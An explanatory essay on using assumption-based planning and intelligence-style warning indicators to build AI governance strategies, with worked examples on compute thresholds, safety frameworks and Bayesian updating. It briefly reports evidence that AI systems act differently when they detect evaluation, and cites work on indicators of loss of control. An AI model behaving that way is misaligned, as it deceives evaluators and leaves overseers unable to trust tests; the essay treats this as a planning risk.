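# Signposts and Warning Indicators in AI Governance Strategy

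## Two planning methods and why AI strategists borrow them

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements meant to control how AI is built and used. An AI governance strategy is a plan for changing some of these over several years. Ministries, AI companies, think tanks and foundations write such strategies, and all of them have to guess, for example, how fast the technology will improve or which governments will cooperate. Signposts and warning indicators are observations that planners agree in advance to look out for, so that they learn early when a guess was wrong. The ideas come from assumption-based planning, which the American research organisation RAND devised for the US Army, and from indications and warning, which intelligence officers developed in the Cold War to catch preparations for an attack.

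For example, a policy institute's strategy might be to put most of its staff behind a single law for five years. The law would require any company that trains an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power to let government testers examine the model before release. The institute reasons that dangerous models take enormous amounts of computing power to train and only a few companies can pay for it, so a small team of testers could cover nearly everything that matters.

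The institute will know within a few years whether the law passed, but finding out whether it did any good will take much longer. If no disaster happens, nobody can tell whether the testers prevented one, and if a disaster does happen, the institute can learn from it only once the harm is done. Meanwhile, the reasoning behind the law may no longer hold. If engineers learn in year two to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, the institute could spend years three to five winning a law that doesn't cover the models it was worried about.

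Planners in other fields also face this difficulty. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) concede in *Assumption-Based Planning* that nobody can prove in the short term that a planning method works, and that following one plan for years cannot prove it either, unless somebody runs a competing plan alongside it. A country that passes an AI law cannot observe what would have happened without it. The institute can check its reasoning about computing power early, and RAND's method begins with roughly that kind of check.

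### Planning from assumptions

RAND developed the method in the late 1980s and early 1990s while helping with Army 21, an exercise in which the Army's Training and Doctrine Command tried to work out how the Army should fight up to 30 years ahead. The planners had been extrapolating trends from data, picking the ones that seemed important, describing the world those trends led to (usually one "most likely" world plus a few variations), and planning for it.

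Dewar and colleagues accept this procedure when the most likely world has, say, at least an even chance of coming about. For much of the Cold War, military planners could count on the Soviet Union remaining the main threat for another 10 or 20 years. After the Soviet empire collapsed, many worlds were possible, and even the most likely one was improbable. Planners commonly responded by preparing for a worst case that included every known threat. But if one of those threats goes away, they cannot tell which preparations to drop without redoing the whole plan.

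The RAND team started instead from what planners already take for granted, which they can find out now. An *assumption*, in this method, is a claim about the future that an organisation's plan depends on. Dewar and colleagues call an assumption "important" only if its failure would force a significant change in the plan, and most assumptions are not important in this narrow sense. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and it had spent a great deal of money preparing to do so. That assumption was not important, because the Army would operate the same way if it sometimes had to fight alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the planned way of fighting would fail without them.

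The method has five steps:

1. Identify the important assumptions under the plan.
2. Find the *vulnerable* ones, meaning those that plausible events could break within the *planning horizon*, the furthest date the plan considers.
3. Define *signposts*, events or thresholds showing that a particular assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Define *shaping actions*, which are meant to make an assumption hold or fail.
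5. Define *hedging actions*, which planners take now to be better prepared if an assumption fails.

Steps three to five all need the results of the first two, but planners can do them in any order.

For Army 21, the team read the draft of the Army's next operating concept, AirLand Battle-Future, and interviewed its writers. Together they agreed on 23 assumptions, of which 15 were explicit in the documents and 8 were implicit. Of the examples that Dewar and colleagues printed, only the implicit ones turned out to be arguably important, which is a good reason to make the effort to look for them.

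To find what might break the assumptions, the team asked colleagues at RAND, nearly half of them serving officers, to imagine waking after 30 years' sleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing the Army's new role. Fourteen people completed all three rounds. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible, and the team matched the questions against the list of assumptions. Four pairings went forward, including one that paired the effectiveness of long-range weapons with a breakthrough in weapons technology. The sample was small and came from one institution, as the team more or less admits, but the purpose was to collect possibilities, not to estimate their odds.

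Signposts were easier to find for some assumptions than for others. For assumptions about weapons, workshop participants could name visible events such as a technology demonstration or the fielding of a new system, and the usual delay between the two gave a rough schedule for the assumption's decline. Political changes were harder to mark. In one imagined future, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, but no single UN intervention would settle whether that was happening. In the same future, the Army turned inward to domestic problems, and participants tried hard but could not find one incident that would clearly signal the change.

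Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book for planners of every kind, replaced the term "important assumption" with "load-bearing assumption". In 1993 a signpost only had to show that an assumption's vulnerability was changing, but in the book it also has to mean that somebody must act. The running example is a dinner on a restaurant patio. A morning forecast of evening rain is a signpost, repairing an unreliable car beforehand is a shaping action, and asking the neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

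By then planners in all four US armed services, at least two foreign militaries, a large water district and a Fortune 100 company had used the method. Dewar admits that it is hard to count the surprises it prevented. He claims instead that a typical application finds one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that the planners had not noticed, and he gives examples such as a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed the boom would continue. The market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. Dewar is describing his own invention, so his account is much stronger evidence that the method finds hidden assumptions than that plans go better afterwards.

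### Watching for an attack

Indications and warning grew out of the narrower problem of learning about a surprise attack before it starts. The Americans already had an advanced system early in the Korean War, according to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a history of the Canadian side of the work. Canada's Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee wanted its own system but at first had to settle for a series of papers titled "Imminence of War".

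Thomas Patton described the American system for monitoring signs of war from the inside in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a secret article in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1959). He thought ordinary intelligence work could not do this adequately, so a specialised effort had grown up beside it. A National Indications Center, with a staff of 25 and a duty officer on call around the clock, gathered possible signs of war from the intelligence agencies. Every Wednesday a Watch Committee of senior officers spent two or three hours reviewing them and drafting its conclusions at the table. Patton admitted that the weekly routine was ponderous, but the agencies learned from it to argue things out together, and in a crisis a conclusion had reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was summoned.

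The method centered on lists that officers drew up in advance. Patton defined an *indicator* as "a major action which the Soviets must take before they are ready for hostilities". An *indication* is evidence that they are taking or have taken that action. He called the distinction essential and complained that everyone in the business, himself included, tended to lose sight of it.

Ramsey and Boerner's *A Study in Indications Methodology* illustrates the difference between an indicator and an indication. The Center's revised list had 123 indicators, one of which was active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface ships. When a Soviet TU-95 flew over the US carrier Constellation, the flight was an indication.

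The two articles use the term slightly differently. Patton's indicator is a step the enemy *must* take, while Ramsey and Boerner describe the list as actions a Soviet-bloc country *might* take if it intended war. Not seeing a necessary step is reassuring if you have a good view of it, but not seeing a merely possible one is much less so. The looser sense is in general use, so an indicator here is anything specified in advance that would be evidence of a development if someone saw it.

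Patton's officers arranged their indicators in four stages, from the long-range build-up of military strength to actions that might come immediately before an attack. The last stage included steps so urgent and costly that a state would be unlikely to take them unless it meant to fight. Some lists were for particular observers. Embassy staff in Moscow, for instance, could note closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, either of which might confirm a suspicion that civil defence preparations were under way. Patton also noted that the lists often went out of date quickly, and that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory one for missiles, which mattered more each year.

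All this was meant to provide *strategic warning*. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, a paper from the US National Intelligence University, explains how Cold War agencies distinguished it from *tactical warning*. Strategic warning came before an attack, ideally while the enemy was still preparing. Tactical warning was notice that the attack had begun, and it could come at any moment between launch and impact. Ramsey and Boerner add that tactical warning relied entirely on mechanical detection devices and would leave a few hours at most, whereas strategic warning meant working out what the enemy intended. A 1979 directive assigned strategic warning to intelligence and excluded tactical warning.

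Later writers have defined the two terms differently. Some now use strategic warning for threats months or years ahead and tactical warning for those days or weeks ahead, while others distinguish them by the scale of the threat or the seniority of the person warned. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, concludes that the intelligence agencies should phase out both terms. The Cold War distinction is still useful for AI because it depends only on whether the harmful thing has started. A distinction based on time requires knowing how many months away the harm is, which is usually the point in dispute with AI.

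### What changes when the subject is AI

Assumption-based planning starts from one's own plan, while indications and warning starts from what an adversary might do. An indications officer could list Soviet war preparations without having read any American strategy. A planner following Dewar and colleagues would ignore any event, however alarming, that broke none of the plan's assumptions.

The two methods therefore have complementary strengths. Warning officers produce a message, and someone else must work out what it means for policy. RAND's method ties every signpost to a named assumption, so when a signpost appears, planners already know which part of the plan is in trouble. But Dewar and colleagues ask only for a preliminary idea of who will do the monitoring, whereas Patton's colleagues had a staff, a weekly timetable and lists for people looking out of train windows.

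Patton also had one main adversary and watched for one kind of event, which a government would have to decide on and prepare for. The policy institute has to watch a technology, which makes no decision to attack; a handful of companies, which publish only some of what they do; a rival state, as in the Cold War; and its own government, since an election could sink the testing law as surely as an engineering advance could. Warning officers looked abroad. *DIA Five-Year Plan Updates Strategic Warning Mission* (Pellerin, 2012), a US Defense Department news story, describes indications and warning as a process for detecting *foreign* developments that could threaten American interests or citizens. Assumption-based planning is not limited to foreign developments, and the Army 21 workshop was already looking for signs of change in American domestic politics.

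A technology may not be the easiest of these to watch, even though the Army 21 workshop did much better with weapons than with politics. Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be genuine as well as unambiguous, and AI models can fail to be genuine signposts in a way that a new anti-tank missile cannot. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) cite evidence that AI systems adjust their behaviour when they detect that someone is evaluating them.

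Their paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, applies indications and warning, an intelligence method, to the danger that an AI system slips beyond its operators' ability to stop or correct it. They chose the method because experts in their working group kept asking whether warning shots had already occurred and how anyone would recognise one, and because they wanted engineers and executives to agree on responses before a critical threshold is crossed. They keep Patton's distinction between indicators, which are behaviours that in theory would signal a loss of control, and indications, which are documented cases. They drop his "must" because nobody knows which steps an AI system would have to take to escape control. Their indicators are therefore signs that might appear beforehand, and a year without indications would be weak evidence of safety.

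### One example, from forecast to trigger

Return to the institute and its law. Its load-bearing assumption is that dangerous models take more computing power to train than the law's threshold.

A *forecast* is a probability that an event will happen by some date. A forecaster might estimate a 30 per cent chance that somebody will train a dangerous model below the threshold within three years. That is useful, but it gives the institute's staff nothing to look for in their daily work.

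An *indicator* is something the staff write down in advance that they will look for, such as a model trained below the threshold that does as well on a standard test of hacking skill as the models the law is meant to catch. If a university group then publishes such a model, that is an indication, though the result might be a fluke, or the test questions may have leaked into the training data.

A *signpost* links the indicator to the assumption and sets how much evidence would show that the assumption is failing. For the assumption about computing power, the institute might choose three such models from different developers within a year.

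A *trigger* is a signpost with a commitment attached. With an *automatic trigger*, the institute commits to a stated action, such as to stop promoting the computing threshold and redraft the bill around test results. With a *reassessment trigger*, it commits only to a review, perhaps a board meeting within 30 days. Patton insisted that nobody could do intelligence warning mechanically, and his experience suggests that a reassessment trigger is better when people have to interpret a pattern of evidence. The drawback is that the board can decide to carry on.

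Either way, the institute needs enough *warning time*, the time between noticing the signpost and needing the response in place. If the third model appears nine months before parliament votes and a redraft takes a year, the institute chose an accurate signpost that left too little time for the redraft.

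## Finding the assumptions an AI strategy depends on

The institute with the testing law knew from the start which assumption its plan depended on, but few organisations do. A strategy document usually describes the future in general terms and then lists what the organisation will do, leaving the reader to work out how one leads to the other. The first two steps of assumption-based planning are a way to work this out. The first finds the load-bearing assumptions, and the second finds the vulnerable ones among them.

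### Reading a plan for what it takes for granted

An assumption can go on the list even if it seems certain. Dewar and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their definition of an assumption because some people will insist that a judgment is a fact. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" sounds like a fact, but somebody had to estimate the number by indirect means. The claim that American AI companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones is also an estimate, and a strategist can easily treat it as settled.

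A written plan is a better place to start than the organisation's current work, which is often a mixture of old plans and improvised adjustments. Events may also have already overturned an assumption behind the current work, which makes it hard for people to think about the original assumptions. Besides the plan, Dewar and colleagues suggest reading related speeches, testimony and studies, interviewing the plan's writers and listening to what they say in meetings.

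A quick way to start finding a strategy's assumptions is to search the text for the word "will". Dewar and colleagues look for sentences about what the organisation will do and ask what each implies about the world. The useful sentences record a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is informative because an army could have stressed defence and must have had some reason not to. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is uninformative because no army would set out to produce bad ones. In an AI strategy, "we will rely on outside evaluators" would be more useful than "we will promote trustworthy AI", because the government could have hired its own evaluators.

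The planner can also search for the word "must." If a strategist writes that a country must lead in AI, the planner should ask what happens if it comes second. The answer is usually an assumption, in this case that the country in second place loses something it can't get back.

Unwritten assumptions take more work to find. The planner has to show where the plan relies on the claim and what would go wrong without it. Another clue is that the writers never discuss what to do if the claim is false. Writers leave out an assumption either because they haven't noticed it or because it is awkward to state. The Army's planners hadn't noticed that they were counting on long-range weapons at least as good as any enemy's. They also assumed that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years, which was awkward for an army to list as an assumption. A ministry's AI strategy probably depends on that ministry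 staying in charge of AI policy, and a company's safety plan probably depends on investors continuing to pay for it.

Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether awkward assumptions should stay unspoken, but they want planners to examine them occasionally, in private if necessary. They also advise writing the first list without regard to politics, so that everyone can see where politics influences it later. Politics isn't always a bad influence. In the 1920s the Army's bureaucracy clamped down on the study of tank warfare, and the study survived only because some officers had the political skill to protect it.

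The next step is to negate each assumption and ask whether the plan would have to change significantly. This test eliminated the Army's assumption about fighting alongside allies and kept the one about effective long-range weapons. Dewar, who is also a mathematician, compares a plan's assumptions to the axioms of a mathematical system in his 2002 book. If you change an axiom, some theorems no longer follow and others are unaffected. The planner is looking for the assumptions that most of the plan depends on.

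The list may still be too long. RAND's team gave no rule for its length, saying only that 2,000 assumptions are clearly too many. Planners can shorten it by counting an assumption as load-bearing only if its failure would force a bigger change to the plan, but Dewar and colleagues advise against doing so early. They think the most dangerous assumptions are judgments that the organisation has come to treat as facts, and somebody tidying the list would delete those as obvious. They also want leaders to approve any cuts, since whoever shortens the list is choosing which surprises the organisation won't prepare for. They worry less about missing an assumption in one round of planning, because each round adds to the list and few items ever leave it.

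### What could break an assumption

Whether an assumption is vulnerable depends on the planning horizon, since almost any assumption could fail eventually. The Army was planning up to 30 years ahead, whereas an AI strategy might cover two or three years.

Planners then collect what Dewar and colleagues call *elements of change*, which are events or conditions that differ from today's, could plausibly come about within the planning horizon and are relevant to the organisation and its plans. People often misjudge plausibility and relevance. Technologists tend to underestimate how quickly change can happen. Swiss watchmakers were among the first to develop quartz watches, but decided the watches were a curiosity with little relevance to their profession and lost their dominance of the market to Japan.

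Ideas can come from any source, including trends, historical parallels, simulations, games and gut feelings, as long as people ask what *could* happen. Analysts keep returning to what they think *will* happen, which produces one best guess instead of the wide range of possibilities they need. Finding the assumptions took detailed knowledge of the organisation, but that knowledge is not necessarily an advantage in imagining possibilities, and outsiders may do it better than insiders.

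RAND's team had no systematic procedure for matching elements of change to assumptions, and described the matching as a creative process. But they insisted on recording every way an assumption could fail. For example, the Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, American voters demanded withdrawal, the United States disbanded its army, or the threat disappeared. The threat did disappear, though planners would not have picked that as the most plausible possibility.

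Dewar and colleagues rank the results by multiplying each assumption's importance by the probability that it fails within the horizon, which they call risk. If the list is still unmanageable, planners can drop the pairs with the lowest risk. They are reluctant to drop these too, because a planner ranking the European possibilities would probably have dropped the end of the Soviet threat.

### A government race to superintelligence

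*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours one of the four, a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. In another, the US National Project, the US government takes increasing control of American AI development and tries to keep the technology away from China and terrorists. It races to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than expert humans at every kind of thinking, and uses the resulting advantage to shut down competing projects abroad.

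Barnett and Scher based the scenario on earlier writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. They think that the strategy is reckless, and they admit that they may have misrepresented the people who proposed it. Opponents have a motive to find as many weak points as possible, so their list shouldn't settle how likely the project is to fail. It is a good source for step one, though, since opponents have no reason to leave out the awkward assumptions. Four of the conditions they identify are clearly load-bearing:

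- *The United States keeps a substantial lead.* China could overtake it, or catch up by stealing models and research secrets. American companies could also give the lead away by releasing strong models openly. Barnett and Scher saw some signs in 2025 that US companies were well ahead, but considered their research secrets poorly secured.
- *Rivals don't attack.* Russia might threaten nuclear war if it saw the Americans trying to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. China might sabotage the project.
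- *Researchers can control superintelligent AI while racing to build it.* The technical problem could turn out to be very hard, or it could be easy and the people in charge could fail anyway because they were in a hurry.
- *Superintelligence gives the United States control over other countries.* A rival might still be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The steps needed to secure the world might also be technically impossible, or too invasive for any democracy to accept.

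The project also depends on superintelligence being within reach of current methods, an assumption its supporters could easily forget to write down. Barnett and Scher mention that superintelligence might take more computing power than the United States owns, or that AI systems doing AI research might produce too little progress to keep the process going.

### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published in April 2026, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller argue that expecting a winner-takes-all race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is itself a danger to the United States. They use AGI loosely for AI that matches or beats people at a fairly wide range of functions and can do much of the work of improving itself. They want the government to make the AI industry more resilient and develop counters to rivals'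 AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They say that avoiding disaster should come first whatever course the technology takes.

That last claim suggests that the strategy needs hardly any assumptions, which makes the strategy a good test of the method. One assumption is that the transition will be long. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast episode about the strategy, Frelinger says that the transition could last much longer than some people imagine, because AI will develop unevenly across fields, and he calls time an asset. If this assumption were false and the transition took a year, protecting data centres would still be worth something, but most of the work would be unfinished when it mattered. The assumption could fail if AI systems quickly took over AI research, and the researchers already include a capacity for self-improvement in their description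 of AGI.

The strategy also depends on resilience being achievable. Mueller compares the hoped-for change to the one between the 1950s, when each superpower feared a surprise attack, and the later 1960s, when both had nuclear forces that could survive one and crises became less intense. Submarines provided much of that ability to survive, and a large data centre is much harder to hide than a submarine. The comparison would fail if there were a cheap and reliable way to disable data centres or corrupt the models inside them.

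Another assumption is that the government can develop counters as fast as rivals develop new weapons. This assumption fails if the weapons change every few months and the government takes years to buy a response.

Finally, rivals have to find the strategy reassuring. Frelinger and Mueller expect states that fear losing everything to behave dangerously, so reducing that fear should make war less likely. But leaders in Beijing might see the Americans fortifying their data centres and conclude that they were preparing for a confrontation.

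A failed assumption can be good news. Mueller doubts that governments have much influence over the speed of AI progress. If the United States and China found a way to limit that speed and check each other's compliance, Rideout would still be workable, but the two governments might have a better option. RAND's method allows for this because planners have to decide whether a change in an assumption would be for better or worse before they design shaping actions.

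Comparing the two strategies also shows which developments are worth watching whichever strategy one favors. The National Project depends on AI progress accelerating itself quickly enough to make a lead decisive, while Rideout depends on this not happening. Evidence that AI systems are speeding up AI research would therefore strengthen the case for the National Project and weaken the case for Rideout. Dewar and colleagues similarly observed that signs in 1985 of an impending Soviet breakup would have affected American assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases and the future of NATO. For AI, Barnett and Scher consider trends in the computing power that advanced systems require useful for understanding all four of their scenarios.

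### A strategy that relies on safety frameworks

A hypothetical government is writing its AI strategy in late 2026. It decides to rely on developers' *safety frameworks* until the end of 2028. These are published policies in which companies link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they promise to have in place. Outside evaluators will test the models and check that companies keep their promises. Ministers will legislate only if this arrangement fails.

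The central paragraph of an AI strategy might read: "Developers will test their models and apply the safeguards in their frameworks. Outside evaluators will confirm the results. If the arrangement fails, the government will introduce legislation."

The first "will" assumes that the tests can find what is dangerous. The second assumes that companies will apply the safeguards even when doing so is expensive. The promise of legislation assumes that there will be time to pass a law and that politicians will want to. The paragraph also relies on an unstated assumption that there will be only a handful of companies to evaluate. A few evaluators can keep up with a handful, but the drafters don't say what they would do if there were forty.

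The drafters may also expect most people to keep using AI through chatbots. The strategy would stay the same if people switched to something else, so that assumption comes off the list. The table lists the five that remain.

| Assumption | What could break it by the end of 2028 | What happens to the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests reveal dangerous capabilities before anyone uses them | Models behave differently under test, or users add tools that the evaluators didn't try | Evaluators approve dangerous models |
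| 2. Developers keep to their thresholds when it costs them | A competitor releases a stronger model first, or investors demand revenue | The frameworks stay on company websites but no longer restrain anyone |
| 3. AI-assisted research doesn't outpace evaluation and lawmaking | AI systems do most of the work of building their successors | Tests go out of date, and a law arrives after the capabilities it covers |
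| 4. Few developers hold the frontier | Training gets cheaper, thieves copy a leading model, or openly released models catch up | Evaluators see a shrinking share of dangerous models |
| 5. A serious incident would produce political action | Ministers blame something other than AI, or another crisis crowds it out | The promised law never comes |

Suppose the planners now score the assumptions as RAND suggests, rating importance from 1 to 10. They might give the assumption that few developers hold the frontier a 50 per cent chance of failing and an importance of 4, since they could repair the scheme by hiring more evaluators. They might give the assumption about tests a 20 per cent chance of failing and an importance of 10, since the whole arrangement depends on it. Multiplying chance by importance gives both a score of 2.0, but they need different responses. The first calls for a budget to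 expand the scheme, and the second for a way to find out that the tests are bad. The probabilities are also guesses, and the planners could reasonably raise the chance that the tests fail to 30 per cent, which would lift that score to 3.0. The scores can help the planners decide what to discuss first, but they are too rough to justify ignoring an assumption.

Scoring the assumptions one at a time also doesn't show how they combine. If each of the five had an 80 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But they aren't independent, because faster AI research would make tests go out of date sooner and also give companies more reason to skip a costly safeguard. The failures would therefore tend to happen together, so the chance that nothing fails is somewhat higher than a third, and the chance that several fail at once is considerably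 higher than if they were independent.

### Assumptions that fail without a sign

The next step in RAND's method is to find signposts, but some assumptions may not have any. One example is the government's assumption that a serious incident would produce political action, which only a serious incident can test. Ministers' reactions to smaller incidents are some guide, but they may ignore small incidents and then panic at a large one, or the other way round.

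The assumption about tests fails in a more troublesome way, because evaluators who miss a dangerous capability write the same report as they would for a model that doesn't have it. The government's main source of information is therefore equally reassuring whether the assumption holds or fails. This problem is more than theoretical, since there is some evidence that AI systems behave differently when they detect an evaluation.

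Sometimes a warning sign is itself the failure it was meant to warn about. One signpost from the Army 21 workshop was a war in which American long-range weapons plainly didn't work. Dewar and colleagues pointed to the anti-tank weapons that surprised people in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, and concluded that the possibility of such surprises is a reason to start some hedging immediately. The National Project has a similar problem at its last stage, because the United States might find out whether superintelligence can defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent only by trying.

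People may also hide the signs. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses game theory to model two states that might prefer mutual restraint to a race for AGI. In each period, a state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but only the prospect of detection can deter a state that would cheat to reach AGI first. Detection also matters less as AGI seems to get closer, because less time is left to punish the cheat. These results follow from the model's assumptions and aren't observations of real governments, but the reasoning about time is simple enough to carry over to any agreement with an unknown deadline.

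The researchers' practical advice doesn't depend on the details of the model. They recommend that states register large computing facilities, license developers, audit their sites and require incident reports, partly because a state that doesn't know what its own AI industry is doing can't prove its compliance to a rival. Planners can sometimes create a sign by requiring disclosure in this way. Our invented government could require developers to tell it whenever they reach one of their own thresholds, which would make it much easier to monitor the assumption that they keep to those thresholds. Where planners can't create a sign, money spent on monitoring is mostly wasted, and the government should hedge instead, for instance by drafting its law now.

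### Useless actions and harmful ones

RAND's test of importance measures how much a plan would have to change if an assumption failed. It leaves out the effects of following the plan before anyone notices the failure. People usually don't notice straight away, and until they do, some of their actions will achieve nothing and others will do damage.

Barnett and Scher list seven ways the National Project could fail, all of which would defeat its purpose and many of which would also be catastrophic. If current methods stall short of human-level AI, the government has spent a great deal of money on something that doesn't work, and may have frightened its rivals for nothing. If researchers can't control superintelligent AI, more funding makes the project more dangerous. One of the open research questions Barnett and Scher mark as most important is how such a project would recognise that its strategy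 had become too dangerous. Rideout draws a milder contrast between ineffective and harmful work. A short transition would leave the protective work unfinished, whereas a rival who mistook that work for war preparations would become more frightened because of it.

If advanced AI spread to many developers, the evaluators in the invented strategy would be less useful, but they would still do some good at the companies they cover. Bad tests could leave the country worse off than if it had no evaluators, because ministers would cite the approvals as a reason not to legislate, and hospitals and banks would buy systems that they might otherwise have treated with more suspicion. Fast AI-assisted research could also make the strategy harmful, because lawmakers would lose time they needed while waiting to see whether the frameworks work.

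Assumptions like these are the most valuable ones to watch, partly because noticing early that an action is harmful prevents damage as well as wasted effort. In AI, that damage might be impossible to undo. Responding is often easier too. A government can stop publishing approvals within days, even if it has no idea what to do next, whereas replacing a useless scheme with a useful one takes time.

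The distinction isn't always clear, because a useless plan can do harm by taking attention that a better one needed, as when an institute spends three years campaigning for a law that covers the wrong models. Planners have to compare the failing plan with what the organisation would otherwise be doing, and that comparison is often a matter of opinion.

The other difficulty is that a harmful failure can also be one of the hardest to see. Bad tests are the clearest example, because the government learns about them mainly from the evaluators who wrote them. The government could pay a separate team to look for capabilities the evaluators missed, and give that team a strong incentive to find some.

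## What makes an indicator informative

The third step of assumption-based planning is to find the few observations that would differ depending on whether the plan's assumptions are holding or failing. A government that relies on developers' safety frameworks could watch speeches, resignations, model releases and leaked memos, but most of what it saw would look much the same either way.

Dewar and colleagues want a signpost to be unambiguous, so that people can agree on what it means, and genuine, meaning that nobody has staged it to mislead them. They expect ambiguity to be the harder problem.

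If the United Nations were taking over as the world's policeman, for instance, nobody would have a reason to fake an intervention, so each one would be a genuine sign. But they think that even if the UN intervened in all of the next seven conflicts, planners still couldn't be sure it had taken on that role. They suggest counting each intervention as evidence for the change and allowing for evidence against it, but they give no rule for how many interventions are enough, so somebody has to judge.

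Deception matters more when the people being observed can gain from it. A buyer, for example, may insist that an offer is final when it isn't. Dewar and colleagues therefore prefer signs that are hard to misrepresent. A company can say that safety is still its priority whether or not this is true, so the government would learn more from the wording of the company's published framework, and even more from a release that the company delayed because of that framework.

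One example shows how planners can turn a vague development into something specific. In the 1980s the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the North Atlantic, which would pay off only if natural gas stayed expensive. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35 per cent of their gas market. If relations improved, they might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas would bring the price down.

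A political thaw in the Soviet Union would have been hard to recognise directly, so Shell's planners asked who would lead a reform movement in Moscow. They drew up a list of politicians and economists that included Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The appointment was informative because it was public and would have been an odd choice for a leader who wanted to change nothing. Dewar and colleagues took this example from Peter Schwartz's book on strategic planning, and success stories tend to leave out the signs that planners watched for but never saw.

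### Comparing rival explanations

Intelligence analysts have turned such advice into checklists. Richards Heuer, whose articles on analysts' biases make up the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), later wrote a handbook of analytic techniques with Randolph Pherson. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides from Pherson's firm, lists five qualities of a good indicator:

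- *Observable*: somebody can collect the evidence in practice. A government can read a company's published policy, but usually not its board minutes.
- *Valid*: the indicator measures what the analyst thinks it measures.
- *Reliable*: different observers looking at the same events would record the same thing.
- *Stable*: it means the same next year as it does now, so that analysts can compare the two.
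- *Unique*: it points to one explanation and not to several.

Uniqueness is the quality that people most easily overestimate. The slides list a fall in reports of gang violence and a fall in emergency calls about gangs among the signs that one gang dominates a neighbourhood. A police chief could read the same figures as proof that the police were winning. The figures become useful only alongside something that good policing wouldn't produce, such as shopkeepers all paying protection money to the same gang.

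To catch this mistake, Pherson Associates has analysts make a table with mutually exclusive scenarios across the top and candidate indicators down the side. For each pair, they rate how likely the indicator is to appear in that scenario, from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". They then move the indicators that best separate the scenarios to the top and discard those that are unlikely in only a few scenarios. In a demonstration about the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, several indicators were highly likely if the group was planning suicide bombings and highly unlikely if it was planning to attack a hotel with small arms. An indicator that was highly likely in both cases might still be worrying, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which attack to prepare for.

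Ramsey and Boerner had tried something similar with the Cold War list of war indicators. They took 28 of the 123 indicators and seven hypotheses, which ranged from a premeditated surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. Five people experienced in warning each scored all 196 pairings from −2 (strong evidence against the hypothesis) to +2 (strong evidence for it).

The judges agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on some others. When Ramsey and Boerner asked for reasons, they found that some of the disagreements were deep, but others arose because the judges had read the hypotheses differently, such as by understanding "limited war" in different ways. Clarifying the definitions removed much of the discrepancy, and the researchers then defined each hypothesis by seven features, including the attacker, the area attacked and the weapons.

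They also compared the patterns of scores across eight of the indicators. Limited war and guerrilla war had very similar patterns, so an officer who saw those eight signs would have struggled to tell one from the other. Premeditated attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation from a smaller war each had a distinct pattern. The experiment had no real outcomes to check against, so it showed only that experts could agree about what a sign meant, not whether they were right.

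### The arithmetic

*Bayes' rule* is a theorem of probability that replaces ratings like "highly likely" with numbers. Its simplest form uses odds. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, because the event would happen once for every four times that it didn't. The CIA article *Theorem for Prediction* puts the rule in these terms:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

An observation's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the observation is if the assumption is failing than if it is holding. An observation with a ratio of 1 isn't evidence either way, however dramatic it is. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the assumption is holding.

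Arbital's online explainer *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* gives an example in which one screened patient is sick for every four who are healthy, and sick patients are three times as likely as healthy ones to turn a tongue depressor black. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives 3 to 4, so a patient with a black tongue depressor has a 43 per cent chance of being sick.

The second assumption in the hypothetical government's strategy is that developers keep to their thresholds even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Suppose the planners start by estimating a 20 per cent chance that this assumption is failing. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

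One possible indicator is that a developer loosens a published threshold just before a release. If the assumption is failing, this has an estimated 0.6 probability of happening over the next year. It could also happen if the assumption is holding, because the developer may have discovered that the old threshold measured the wrong thing, but the estimated probability is then 0.15. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.15, which is 4. If the odds that the assumption is failing were 1 to 4 beforehand, seeing the indicator raises them to 4 to 4, a 50 per cent chance.

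Among 100 hypothetical governments in the same position, the assumption is failing for 20, and 12 of those see a loosened threshold. It is holding for the other 80, and 12 of those also see one. A government that sees a loosened threshold is therefore equally likely to be in either group.

A second indicator is *a safety researcher resigns publicly*. The planners give it a probability of 0.8 if the assumption is failing, which is higher than for the loosened threshold. But AI companies employ many safety researchers, and some will resign publicly in any year, so the planners give it a probability of 0.6 even if the assumption is holding. The ratio of the two probabilities is only 1.33, so a public resignation would raise their estimate of the chance of failure from 20 to 25 per cent.

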